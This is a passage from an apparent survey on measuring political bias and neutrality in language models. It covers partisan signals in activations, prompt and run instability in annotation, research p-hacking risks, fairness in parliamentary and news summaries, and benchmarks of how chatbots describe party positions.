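A model may still respond to a speaker's party after the name is removed. In Törnberg's test, GPT-4 could usually guess an American politician's party from a single tweet. Tam (2026) found in *The Amplifying Mirror* that a model can also carry information about the party that doesn't show in its answers. The study used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When asked for the author's party, the model was right 64.4% of the time.

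Tam then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations, the numbers that each of its 32 layers computes as it processes a text. A single direction in the layer 18 activations separated the parties well. Given one randomly chosen tweet from each party, the probe ranked the Republican one as more Republican 94.5% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 64.4%, because it is for pairs of tweets and the probe had learned from labelled examples. It shows, however, that the activations contain a strong partisan signal even when the text is the only input.

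The direction also affects what the model writes. Tam had the model complete the phrase "Medicare for All would" while pushing its activations to one side or the other. The model described the policy as "more equitable and effective" when pushed to the left and as "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right. Removing the direction didn't reliably produce neutral text, since the completion then called the policy "a step back for patient care". Tam studied text generation in one small model, so the experiment doesn't show that the same direction changes stance labels. But it suggests that deleting one internal feature isn't enough to make a model party-blind.

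A speech's topic can also suggest a party. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) reports that its model, when asked to explain its labels, associated climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, regardless of what the article argued. A model that makes these associations may label a Republican's speech on climate policy as left-leaning because of its subject, even if it isn't told the speaker's party.

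Yeste and colleagues replaced the leaders' names, parties, campaign hashtags and account names in the Spanish posts with placeholders. With no author named, Abascal's posts still averaged −0.35, against 0.28 for Feijóo's and 0.47 for Sánchez's. The gap between Abascal and the other two was much larger than the effect of any name. The model may have recognized Abascal's positions, but the posts also differed in subject. More than half of Abascal's were about corruption, compared with about 5% of Sánchez's, and posts on corruption scored low even with no author named, so the averages can't separate the two explanations.

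Fictional names help when the politician is the target of the sentiment being classified. In an earlier study of seven models, *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) replaced the names of 1,319 politicians with invented ones that matched their gender, age and country. The models' labels varied less from name to name and in most cases became slightly more accurate, but some inconsistency remained. Researchers testing chatbots' answers to voters have also tried anonymous party labels, as in *Polistemics* (2026).

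More thorough anonymization soon damages the text. A post that defends the government's record still points to Sánchez after a researcher removes the names, and cutting the defence would also remove the post's stance. Yeste and colleagues also kept the names of other politicians, because many posts, especially those about corruption, would have had little content without them.

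## How prompts, models and repeated runs change the result

After removing a party's name, a researcher still chooses a model, a prompt and settings, and each choice can change the labels. Labels are stable across runs if repeating the same prompt on the same model produces the same labels. They are stable across rewordings (prompt stability) if rephrasing the prompt without changing its meaning doesn't change them, and stable across models if a different model produces the same labels.

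Instability matters for neutrality because it may not affect all parties equally. Suppose two parties each publish 100 statements on immigration. Party A publishes 50 clearly positive, 40 clearly negative and 10 vague statements, while party B publishes 35 clearly positive, 25 clearly negative and 40 vague ones. The score is again the positive share minus the negative share. The codebook has no rule for vague statements, and three reasonable prompts lead the model to treat them differently.

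| Label for vague statements | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +10 | +10 |
| Positive | +20 | +50 |
| Negative | 0 | −30 |

The researcher's choice of prompt determines whether B scores the same as A on friendliness to immigration, 30 points higher or 30 points lower.

Prompts can also change real figures substantially. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, the open model Mistral labelled 37.1% of tweets about abortion as "against" when the prompt had a safety framing, and 53.9% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. Both figures were well below the reference share of 67.5%. A researcher who tried only one of these prompts would miss the difference of about 17 points between them. Other prompt changes have less effect than intended, such as the instruction to disregard party names in the Austrian experiment.

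### Running the same prompt again

A model produces text in small pieces called tokens. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If it gives "positive" a probability of 55% and "neutral" 45%, two runs will produce different labels about half the time. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so it answers "positive" every time, even though "neutral" was almost as likely.

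Small differences in how the hardware performs calculations can also shift the probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found these shifts negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the probability of a vague statement's label is likely to fall. The overall effect can still be tiny. In *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025), recent open models sorted websites five times at a temperature of 0, and the standard deviation of their accuracy never exceeded 0.008.

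Users of commercial models have less control. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of medical records, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature setting when accessed through Amazon's cloud service. The service also offered no way to fix the seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

### Prompt stability scores

*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) advised researchers to paraphrase their prompt, label some texts with each version and compare the results. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) automated this check in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*. A separate program paraphrases the researcher's prompt but keeps the required answer format. The model labels the same texts with each version, and the score is Krippendorff's alpha, with each version counted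 as a coder. Running one prompt repeatedly and counting each run as a coder gives a score for stability across runs.

The paraphrasing program has its own temperature setting. At low temperatures its paraphrases stay close to the original prompt, but at high ones they may change meaning or become garbled. A score that falls only at high temperatures is therefore not a major concern. If the score falls while the paraphrases still mean the same thing, the labels depend on wording that shouldn't matter. Barrie and colleagues use an alpha of 0.8 as a reference point, not a strict pass mark.

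Researchers tested GPT-3.5 on 12 tasks, with ten paraphrases of the prompt at each of 25 temperatures. Results for most tasks were stable when they ran the same prompt 30 times, but less stable when they reworded it. When the model labelled tweets as for or against Donald Trump, agreement (measured by alpha) fell below 0.8 or fluctuated widely even with close paraphrases. This did not happen when the model guessed a senator's party from a tweet or placed British manifestos on the left or right.

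Some of the instability came from formatting errors. When the model sorted survey answers by political issue, it often failed to follow the required format, and stability improved sharply once Barrie and colleagues removed the malformed outputs. Removing them helped little when the model guessed how people voted from profiles that left out their political views. GPT-4o-mini, a newer model, was generally more stable on the worst tasks, but not on guessing votes. The full set of tests cost about $158. A version with 2% of the data cost about $3 and showed the same basic patterns for most tasks.

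A model can have a perfect stability score and still be severely biased. Suppose parties A and B each make 100 statements, 20 of them hostile. One model correctly labels all the hostile statements but also labels the same 15 harmless statements by B hostile, in every run and under every wording. Its alpha is 1, and B always appears 15 percentage points more hostile than A. Another model gets each label wrong with a probability of 10%, at random. The alpha between two of its runs is only about 0.53, but on average it labels 26% of each party's statements hostile. Taking the most common label from five runs would cut the second model's error rate to below 1% but leave the first model's errors unchanged.

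### Popular advice put to the test

Guides to labelling with LLMs often recommend using a large model, putting examples in the prompt, telling the model to act as an expert, or asking it to reason step by step. McLaren and colleagues tested this advice with six open models on four tasks. The models rated speakers' approval of proposals in debates between EU finance ministers, classified European Parliament speeches by whether they presented climate impacts as near or distant, rated the tone of economic news, and sorted speeches from New Zealand's parliament by topic. All the models ran on the same type of hardware with the same prompt templates.

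A different model came first on each task. Larger models didn't reliably do better. In the DeepSeek R1 family, average performance peaked at the version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and then dropped sharply. McLaren and colleagues found that the developers had built that version on a Llama model and the next sizes up on Qwen, a difference that wasn't shown in the names the software displayed.

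The other recommendations sometimes helped and sometimes did serious damage, as these F1 scores show:

| Change to the prompt | Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add examples | DeepSeek R1, climate | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Add step-by-step reasoning | Llama 3.1, climate | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Add an expert role | Llama 3.1, climate | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Add step-by-step reasoning | DeepSeek R1, economic news | 0.71 | 0.47 |

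Examples slightly lowered the average scores of GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two models that had done best without them. Differences of a few hundredths may partly be chance, because the models ran with random sampling, but chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 0.57 to 0.23. McLaren and colleagues didn't compare errors between parties, so their study shows that settings change accuracy but doesn't show whether they favour one side.

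### Opposite findings from the same broadcasts

Models with similar accuracy can still make different mistakes. For example, two models that each answer 70% of questions correctly will disagree on 60% of them if they never miss the same one. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang compared models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from a standard test. Pairs of strong models disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions, even with the same prompts and no random sampling.

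Such differences explain the reversed result in Yang and Wang's reanalysis of Russian state television broadcasts. The original 2019 study, by Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal, used crowd workers' labels and found that the broadcasts were about 24 percentage points more likely to attribute good economic news than bad news to Russian officials. Labels from gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B produced the same pattern, while labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B reversed it.

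Gemma and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half of the news items. The crowd workers' labels may be wrong, but the two models can't both be right when they disagree. A researcher who used only one model would have no reason to suspect that the other would have led to the opposite conclusion.

Models can also agree on the direction of an effect but exaggerate its size. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* examined 9,830 news articles that experts had labelled left, centre or right. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned (trained further) on human labels also labelled the articles. The study measured each article's tone towards various topics once and used the same scores in every comparison, so only the ideology labels differed.

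Articles about Donald Trump tended to be labelled more right-wing when their tone was more favourable. The figures below show the estimated effect on the label of moving from a fairly negative tone (the 25th percentile) to a fairly positive one (the 75th). A value of 1 is the distance from left to centre or from centre to right.

| Source of the ideology labels | Estimated shift to the right |
|---|---|
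| Human experts | 0.135 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.255 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.316 |

Across topics, the models without fine-tuning overstated the link by a factor of roughly two to three. This factor is uncertain because the estimate for Trump based on human labels has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.27. Llama also produced the tone scores, which may have strengthened the link in its own results, but that wouldn't explain GPT-4o-mini's result.

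### Wrong conclusions by accident and by design

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasonable choices of model and prompt lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, including stance, ideology and manifesto topics, with five to seven prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

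For each hypothesis, they ran the analysis once with human labels and again with every set of model labels. A model's labels led to a wrong conclusion if they produced a statistically significant difference that the human labels didn't show, missed one that they did show, or reversed its direction. The overall risk is

risk = (false findings + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

The rate of false findings covers hypotheses for which the human labels show no difference, and the other two rates cover hypotheses for which the labels show one. Dividing the sum of the three rates by two therefore gives the average error rate for the two groups.

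| Source of labels | False findings | Missed | Reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The best models led to a wrong conclusion almost a third of the time, and the smallest were barely better than random labels. Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. A result with a p-value of 0.04 using human labels and 0.06 using a model's labels counts as a missed difference, although the two estimates may be nearly identical. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, where the rate approached 70%, but they also occurred well away from it. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, its estimated size was off by about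 40% on average.

Baumann and colleagues excluded texts on which the human coders disagreed, so the risk could be higher for vague political statements. It could also be lower with today's models, which are much more capable than GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. The risk fell as models improved, but with diminishing returns. Among the Llama models, it dropped by 14 points between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and by only 5 more between 8 billion and 70 billion.

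More accurate labels lowered the risk of wrong conclusions, though on one task a combination with an F1 of 0.93 still led to them half the time. Adding detail or examples to the prompt made little difference to the risk once accuracy was taken into account. High agreement among human coders didn't predict a low risk. Human labels reduced the risk most, and using 1,000 of them without any model labels lowered the overall risk to about 20%. Corrections such as DSL prevented many false findings but caused more real differences to be missed.

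These rates describe accidental errors, where a researcher picks one reasonable combination of model and prompt and reports the result. Someone who wants a particular result can try many combinations and report only the one that produces it. If each combination independently had a 26% chance of a false finding, trying ten would produce at least one false finding about 95% of the time (1 − 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.95).

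In the study, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false finding for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference. The 18 models and at least five prompts gave about 90 or more combinations per task, which suggests that many combinations make the same mistakes. Choosing among them could also hide 98.1% of real differences and reverse 68.3%. Restricting the choice to the seven best models still allowed false findings for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no real difference. A reader who sees only the final prompt can't tell whether the researcher chose it for its result.

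### Remedies and their costs

Using a fixed model version lets others check the work. Anyone can store an open model and rerun it years later, while a company can change or withdraw a commercial one. However, the best open models lag behind the best commercial ones, and a fixed version keeps its mistakes. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends recording the model version, settings and date and archiving the raw output, because even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical results. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) argues that researchers should replace exact repetition with a probabilistic standard, since human coders aren't perfectly consistent either.

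Researchers can also register their model, prompt and analysis in advance. But Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that a researcher can first try prompts on an existing model and then register the one that works. They propose registering the whole procedure, including the criteria for which models are good enough to use, and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. During their study, the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

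Thomas and colleagues tested the idea with 20 models and 11 prompts and settings on two tasks where the true effect was zero. One task was to find AI-written texts among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots could have written them. The other was to pick which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. When a combination of prompt and settings produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

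The diary result, 73%, is close to what chance alone would produce. An effect counted as false if the model picked the later day in at least 53 of 100 diaries. A model that guessed at random would do that about 31% of the time, so about 69% of its false effects would disappear on the next attempt. The procedure protects against lucky results, but there is less evidence that it protects against a prompt that pushes most models in the same direction. It also can't remove a political slant that the old and new models share.

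A third remedy is to report the result for every reasonable combination of model and prompt. In the opening example, the researcher would report differences of 0, +30 and −30 points and conclude that the statements don't show which party is friendlier to immigration. This takes more computing, and the researcher still decides which combinations are reasonable. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) notes that comparing several prompts identifies only the best of an arbitrary set. If most of the models share a slant, their agreement will make a biased result look robust.

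Human labels can help a researcher choose between combinations, but not if the researcher uses the same labels both to improve the prompt and to report its accuracy. McLaren and colleagues recommend adjusting the prompt on one human-labelled sample and testing the final version on another. Researchers who can't label two samples can give the model the human coders' codebook unchanged. In the two-party example, a codebook rule that vague statements are neutral would exclude the other two treatments before anyone saw the results.

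## Summaries that represent every speaker fairly

A summary of a parliamentary debate can leave out a speaker's points, attribute points to a speaker who never made them, or change a speaker's tone. Suppose a Green member tells parliament that an asylum bill "breaks the refugee convention and will put families on the street". A summary might omit her entirely, credit her with a colleague's demand to abolish border checks, or report that she "raised concerns about the bill". The last change, called softening, also affects chatbots' answers to voters.

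Errors in a summary become a bias when they affect some groups of speakers more often than others. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation*, distinguish two such biases. Inclusion bias means that the summary leaves out more of what some groups said. Hallucination bias means that it attributes more claims unsupported by the speeches to some groups than to others.

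Recall and precision, the measures used for labels, can distinguish inclusion bias from hallucination bias. If the Green member made four points and the summary credits her with three, only two of which she made, recall is 50% (two of her four points) and precision is 67% (two of the summary's three). Inclusion bias appears as lower recall for one group than for the others, and hallucination bias appears as lower precision. Neither measure detects softening well, because a softened point may still count as a match.

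### Why ordinary scores miss a swapped speaker

Researchers usually score summaries automatically by comparing them with the source. ROUGE, an older score, counts the words and phrases the two texts share. BERTScore, a newer one, matches each word with the most similar word in the other text, so a paraphrase can also score well, but neither score measures whether the summary attributes statements to the right speakers.

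Cunningham and colleagues use a toy debate about doughnuts to show that a false summary can score higher than a fair one. A summary that reversed two speakers' positions scored 0.72, while a fair paraphrase scored 0.62. The reversed summary kept most of the original wording but attributed it to the wrong people.

Their solution is to test whether a reader could recover each speaker's position from the summary. A model first condenses every speech into a short note that lists the issue, the speaker's position, the argument and any proposal. Once the debate summary is written, another model receives only that summary and a speaker's name, and tries to fill in the same note. BERTScore then compares the two notes. The second note is empty if the summary ignored the speaker, and if the summary swapped two speakers, the second note for each contains the wrong position. Three people checked this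 recovery step for 30 speakers and found that it succeeded 96% of the time.

The method has two weaknesses. A model also wrote the original note, so if the note softens "breaks the refugee convention" to "raises legal concerns", a summary that repeats the milder version still gets a full score. BERTScore also gives partial credit for opposite positions, since "supports the ban" and "opposes the ban" share most of their words. The test is probably better at finding missing speakers than softened or reversed positions.

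### Who gets lost in the European Parliament

Cunningham and colleagues applied the test to 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Five models produced 2,000 summaries of the debates, using several methods and working both from the original multilingual transcripts and from the Parliament's official translations.

Speaking order had the largest effect on how fairly summaries represented each speaker. All five models underrepresented people who spoke in the middle of a debate, unless they worked in stages. This fits the well-known tendency of language models to make better use of material near the beginning or end of a long input. Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't solve the problem, but working in stages, starting with a summary of each speech, reduced the effect of speaking order in every model.

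The debates date from 2005 and 2006, and the Parliament's party groups have changed since then. The models may also have seen these debates in training, because researchers have long used the Parliament's proceedings to build translation systems. But an earlier version of the study used 93 debates from 2019 to 2025 and also found that speaking order mattered. Its fitted curves imply the scores below for speakers at different points in a debate. A score near 0 means almost nothing about the speaker could be recovered from the summary.

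| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Phi-4 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first speakers, while the two small open models, Mistral and Phi-4, favoured the last. Claude and GPT-4.1 would therefore give an advantage to a ruling party whose minister opens the debate, and the small models to a party whose members speak last. These advantages come from speaking order rather than politics, but they could look like political bias to anyone who compared the parties' coverage without checking that order.

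In this earlier version, every method started from notes on the individual speeches, but the notes alone didn't remove the effect. The best method added a stage in which the model condensed all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals separately before combining them. With it, GPT-4.1's scores for the first, middle and last speakers were nearly equal, at 0.26, 0.27 and 0.24. Claude's scores also became more even (0.26, 0.20 and 0.19), but mainly because the first speakers were covered less.

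In these debates, the instruction to treat speakers equally raised GPT-4.1's average score from 0.25 to 0.31 and left the small models' scores almost unchanged. Claude's summaries covered the first speakers more thoroughly but the others no better, which widened the gap between them.

Language also mattered, though less than speaking order. In the 2005–2006 debates, every model represented speakers less faithfully when the speakers used a language with relatively little text available for training. Working in stages didn't help. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the gap between languages to the models' training data, but it remained when the models worked from official translations, so difficulty reading the original language can't be the whole explanation. The translations may have lost some detail, or speakers of different languages may have given different kinds of speeches.

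### Which parties the summaries favour

After adjusting for speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues found that most models represented speakers from left-of-centre groups more completely than other speakers. They plot the differences but don't give figures for them. The pattern appeared in all the Claude models. In the smaller open models, it could be measured only when the models worked in stages. With simpler methods, these models left out so many speakers that any difference between parties was hidden, so an audit using only those methods would have missed the bias.

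The left-of-centre groups mainly had higher recall, which points to inclusion bias. The evidence on hallucination bias is weaker because the researchers set a speaker's precision to 1 whenever a summary left that speaker out. They did this because a summary can't misquote someone it omits, but it makes the groups that the models omitted most often appear to be the most accurately quoted.

In the earlier version, which used debates from 2019 to 2025, Claude's summaries were more faithful to The Left than to other groups, especially the far-right Identity and Democracy group, so the tilt isn't limited to old debates. Its cause is unknown. A model with left-wing opinions might attend more closely to left-wing speeches. But speakers on the left may also have made more concrete proposals, and the notes have a line for proposals that a speech mostly attacking the government would leave blank. The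 party comparison adjusts for when people spoke but not for how they argued. As with unequal error in labels, the tilt alone doesn't prove that the model's opinions are responsible.

### News summaries and the missing centre

News summaries pose a similar problem, with outlets in place of speakers. For *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) collected 742 articles about 181 events, each covered by left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning American outlets. They tested 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

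In one test, the models received equal numbers of articles from each side. A separate program then estimated how much of each summary leaned left, centre or right, and a balanced summary should have scored a third for each. These are four of the results:

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 27% | 22% | 51% |
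| Llama 3, 70 billion | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 25% | 9% | 66% |

The centre's share was too low in all 13 models, ranging from 4% to 22%. Small Qwen models tilted left, while most Gemma and Llama models tilted right.

The centre may seem to be missing partly because of the way it was measured. A third each is the right target only if the program would also rate the original articles as a third left, a third centre and a third right. If it rarely rates short texts as centrist, even a balanced summary will seem to lack the centre. The labels for the articles are also coarse, since each article was given its publisher's rating.

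Larger models weren't reliably fairer. Huang and colleagues used five measures: neutral tone, equal shares for the three sides, shares that match the input, coverage of the people and organizations in the articles, and faithfulness to the articles' tone towards them. Medium-sized models generally had the best overall balance, but no model family did well on all five. The full collection had more left-leaning articles. On that collection, the two models that came closest to equal shares (Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 72B) were the two worst at matching the input, so they rank as the fairest or the least fair depending on which of these two measures the reader prefers.

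Instructions to be fair improved some measures in some models, but with them the summaries from all three model families covered fewer of the people and organizations in the articles. The order of the articles, unlike the order of speeches in the parliamentary debates, made no significant difference in any of 195 statistical tests. This is probably because each event had only three to nine articles, while a debate can have dozens of speeches, and because a news summary doesn't have to report what each source said.

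The direction of a model's political bias can also depend on the kind of text it summarizes. In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 13 earlier language models and found that all of them overrepresented left-leaning tweets. When the same models summarized news articles, most of them overrepresented right-leaning articles, so a fixed political preference would not explain both results.

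An older study, *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024), did find a fairly consistent tilt. It gave four models 20,344 American news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Each model wrote three summaries of every article: an ordinary one, one from a Democratic perspective and one from a Republican perspective. The researchers then trained programs to tell the ordinary summaries from the partisan ones, and calculated an index by subtracting the success rate for Republican summaries from the rate for Democratic ones. If a program can pick out the Democratic summaries 55% of the time and the Republican ones 58% of the time, the index is 55 − 58 = −3 points, which means the ordinary summaries are slightly closer to the Democratic ones.

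The average index was −2.8. The largest tilt towards the Democrats was −9.5, for Google's PaLM 2 on guns, while Vicuna, a small open model, scored +1.3 on the same subject. But the index does not take the original articles into account. If an article leaned left, a faithful summary would resemble the Democratic version more closely, and this would appear in the index as bias by the model. The models are also several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

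### Ten speakers against one

All these measurements depend on how much space each side should get. Suppose 11 members speak for equal lengths of time in a debate on the asylum bill, ten from party A, which has 120 seats, and one from party B, which has 30. Party A's speakers repeat three arguments for the bill, and party B's speaker makes two arguments against it. A model has 330 words to summarize the debate.

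| Rule | Words for party A | Words for party B | What the rule treats as equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space per speaker | 300 | 30 | Members who spoke |
| Equal space per party | 165 | 165 | Parties |
| Space by seats | 264 | 66 | Seats in parliament |
| Space by novelty | 198 | 132 | Distinct arguments |

Party B's share of a summary of the same debate ranges from 9% to half, depending on which of the four rules the summary follows. A critic who prefers one rule could call the other three summaries biased.

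A summary can be considered neutral if it treats every member who spoke the same way. The tests on the European Parliament use this standard, under which a model is biased if it represents some speakers less faithfully than others. The standard suits an official record, but it lets a party gain space by sending more people to make the same point. The summary also reproduces any inequality in who was allowed to speak.

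Per-party neutrality means giving each party's case an equal hearing, however many people present it. *Who Speaks Matters* (Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari, 2026) presents ParliamentRAG, a working system along these lines for the Italian Chamber of Deputies. The system writes one section for each of the ten parliamentary groups, whatever their size, and chooses one lead speaker per group, mainly based on committee work, earlier speeches and bills. If it finds no evidence of a group's position, it states that it found none.

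In ParliamentRAG, a language model marks where each quotation should go, and ordinary software copies the passage from the transcript. In a test on 15 topics, all of its quotations were therefore verbatim, compared with about 95% for Google's NotebookLM, a general tool for working with documents. Copying prevents invented quotations, but a verbatim quotation can still misrepresent a speech if it comes from an untypical passage. Six experts, including parliamentary journalists and policy analysts, rated the two systems without knowing which was which. They saw no difference in balance in 72% of comparisons, though NotebookLM's prompt also asked for a section on each group.

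Giving each party equal space can make a fringe view look as common as a widely held one. In the example, B's speaker gets ten times as many words as the average speaker from A. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a theoretical work on choosing statements to represent a population, calls it highly misleading to give two opposing opinions equal space when far more people hold one of them. It requires a group's share of the space to reflect its share of the population. Under equal space per party, a party could also double its space by splitting in two.

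Dividing the summary by seats applies proportionality to voters instead of speakers. B won a fifth of the seats, so it gets a fifth of the summary, even though it supplied only one of the 11 speakers. Under this rule, neutrality means respecting the election result. But the rule favours whoever is already in power, and the number of seats has no bearing on what was said in the debate, which is what a summary is supposed to report. If B's speaker exposed a serious flaw in the bill, a fifth of the space might be too little.

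**Dividing space by novelty** gives every distinct argument the same amount, however often it is repeated. The reader learns more per word, but someone has to decide which arguments are distinct. "The bill will save money" and "The current system costs too much" could count as one argument or two, and a model that splits one party's arguments more finely than another's will give that party more space. A speaker can also gain space by raising many minor points.

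Li and colleagues propose a measure, "equal coverage", that accounts for repetition without counting arguments. An average sentence of the summary should be equally likely to reflect a text from either side. If all ten of A's speakers make the same argument, one sentence can cover them all, so a fair summary gives A and B one sentence each. If each of the ten makes a different argument, A needs ten sentences to B's one. The measure therefore matches equal space per party when A's speakers repeat each other, and equal space per speaker when they don't.

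Some evidence suggests that readers prefer equal coverage to strict proportionality. Li and colleagues asked people to judge the fairness of 25 summaries of product reviews, chosen because the two measures disagreed on them. The judgments agreed with equal coverage in 17 cases and with proportionality in eight. But people may judge summaries of parliamentary debates differently, because members of parliament represent voters and product reviewers don't.

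If nobody specifies a rule, summaries are likely to underrepresent the small party. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on collections of opinions from Americans, who stated whether they thought their view differed from most people's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries represented these self-described minority views slightly less well, by up to 0.08 points on tariff policy and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. Opinions that a program identified as unusual were also represented slightly less well, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, whereas randomly chosen groups differed by no more than 0.002.

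The rules also differ in how they treat dissent within a party. Suppose one of A's ten speakers disagrees with the party and opposes the bill for a new reason. Equal space per speaker gives the dissenter 30 words. Equal space per party gives the dissenter about 16 words, or none if a lead speaker represents the whole party. Dividing space by seats gives about 26 words, and dividing it by novelty gives 55, because the dissenter's reason is now one of six distinct arguments.

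A summary can state how many speakers took each side instead of relying on space alone to convey support. For example, "Nine of A's ten speakers backed the bill, while one joined B's only speaker in opposing it" takes fewer than 20 words. The model can then use the remaining words to explain the arguments, and a reader won't mistake a long explanation of B's case for evidence that many members share it.

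## Answering voters' questions about parties and candidates

A voter can ask a chatbot to describe what the Greens want to do about rents, to compare them with the Free Democrats, or to recommend which of the two parties to vote for. Neutrality requires something different in each case.

To describe a party's position neutrally, a chatbot states it in a way the party would accept as its own, without praise or criticism, and says so if the party hasn't taken a clear stand. A comparison can still be slanted even if every sentence meets this standard, for example if it takes one party's position from a manifesto and the other's from a hostile newspaper. A neutral comparison covers the same issues for each party, with the same kind of source and the same level of detail. To recommend a party, the chatbot also needs a rule for matching a voter's opinions to a party. It can apply the same rule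 to all parties, but the facts don't determine which rule is right.

### From the parties' own answers to a chatbot's version

Voting advice applications, online tools that compare a voter's views with the parties' positions, have existed since at least the mid-2000s. Examples include Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Netherlands' StemWijzer. The organizers write statements such as "Germany should continue to support Ukraine militarily". Each party says whether it agrees, disagrees or is neutral, and can explain why. Voters respond to the same statements, and the program ranks the parties by how closely their answers match the voter's.

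One common method counts "disagree" as 0, "neutral" as 0.5 and "agree" as 1, and adds up the differences. In this invented example, the voter is equally close to both parties:

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep supporting Ukraine militarily | agree | agree | neutral |
| Cap rents | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Set a motorway speed limit | neutral | neutral | disagree |
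| **Distance from the voter** | | 1 | 1 |

Party B is closer to the voter if rents count double (a distance of 1, against 2 for party A), but party A is closer if Ukraine counts double (1, against 1.5 for party B). The choice of statements and weights therefore affects the result. However, anyone can inspect those choices, and the parties state their own positions.

Voters can ask a chatbot about whatever matters to them instead of answering fixed questions. The chatbot then has to find the party's position or recall it from training, reword it and choose how certain to sound. *Polistemics* cites earlier tests in which such systems departed from the parties' official positions by 25% to 54%. Parties can approve their entries in the Wahl-O-Mat but never see most of what chatbots tell voters about them.

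Chatbots may reach people whom voting advice applications miss. Atkinson and Saproza (2026) point out in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* that these applications mostly attract young, highly educated people with a strong interest in politics, who need the least help.

### Six kinds of evidence

The *Polistemics* benchmark tests only how models describe party positions. It uses 485 positions of seven German and eight Dutch parties, taken from the Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer for the 2025 national elections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash had to give a party's position on a statement, with a source text supplied in the prompt. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the search for sources, where a chatbot can also go wrong.

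The researchers judged the answers on faithfulness, impartiality and calibration. A faithful answer reports the party's stance and reasons accurately and invents nothing. An impartial answer neither endorses nor condemns the position, adds no loaded language, doesn't soften the party's own language and doesn't present the party's opinions as facts. A calibrated answer is as certain as the evidence is strong, so the model should give a definite answer when the source is clear, and otherwise state that the source is unclear and not fill the gap from memory.

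For the clear version, a language model rewrote each party's explanation as a paragraph of four to six sentences that opens with the party's stance. The researchers then altered the evidence in five ways. The scores below are the share of checks that the answers passed, averaged across the three models on the German election.

| Evidence | What the model received | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The party's position and reasons | 97% |
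| Noisy | The same passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | within 1 point of 97% |
| False | The position of a distant party with the opposite stance, under this party's name | within 1 point of 97% |
| Absent | No passage | 86% |
| Vague | A passage that discusses the issue without revealing the party's stance | 85% |
| Contradictory | The party's passage and one with the opposite stance | 80% |

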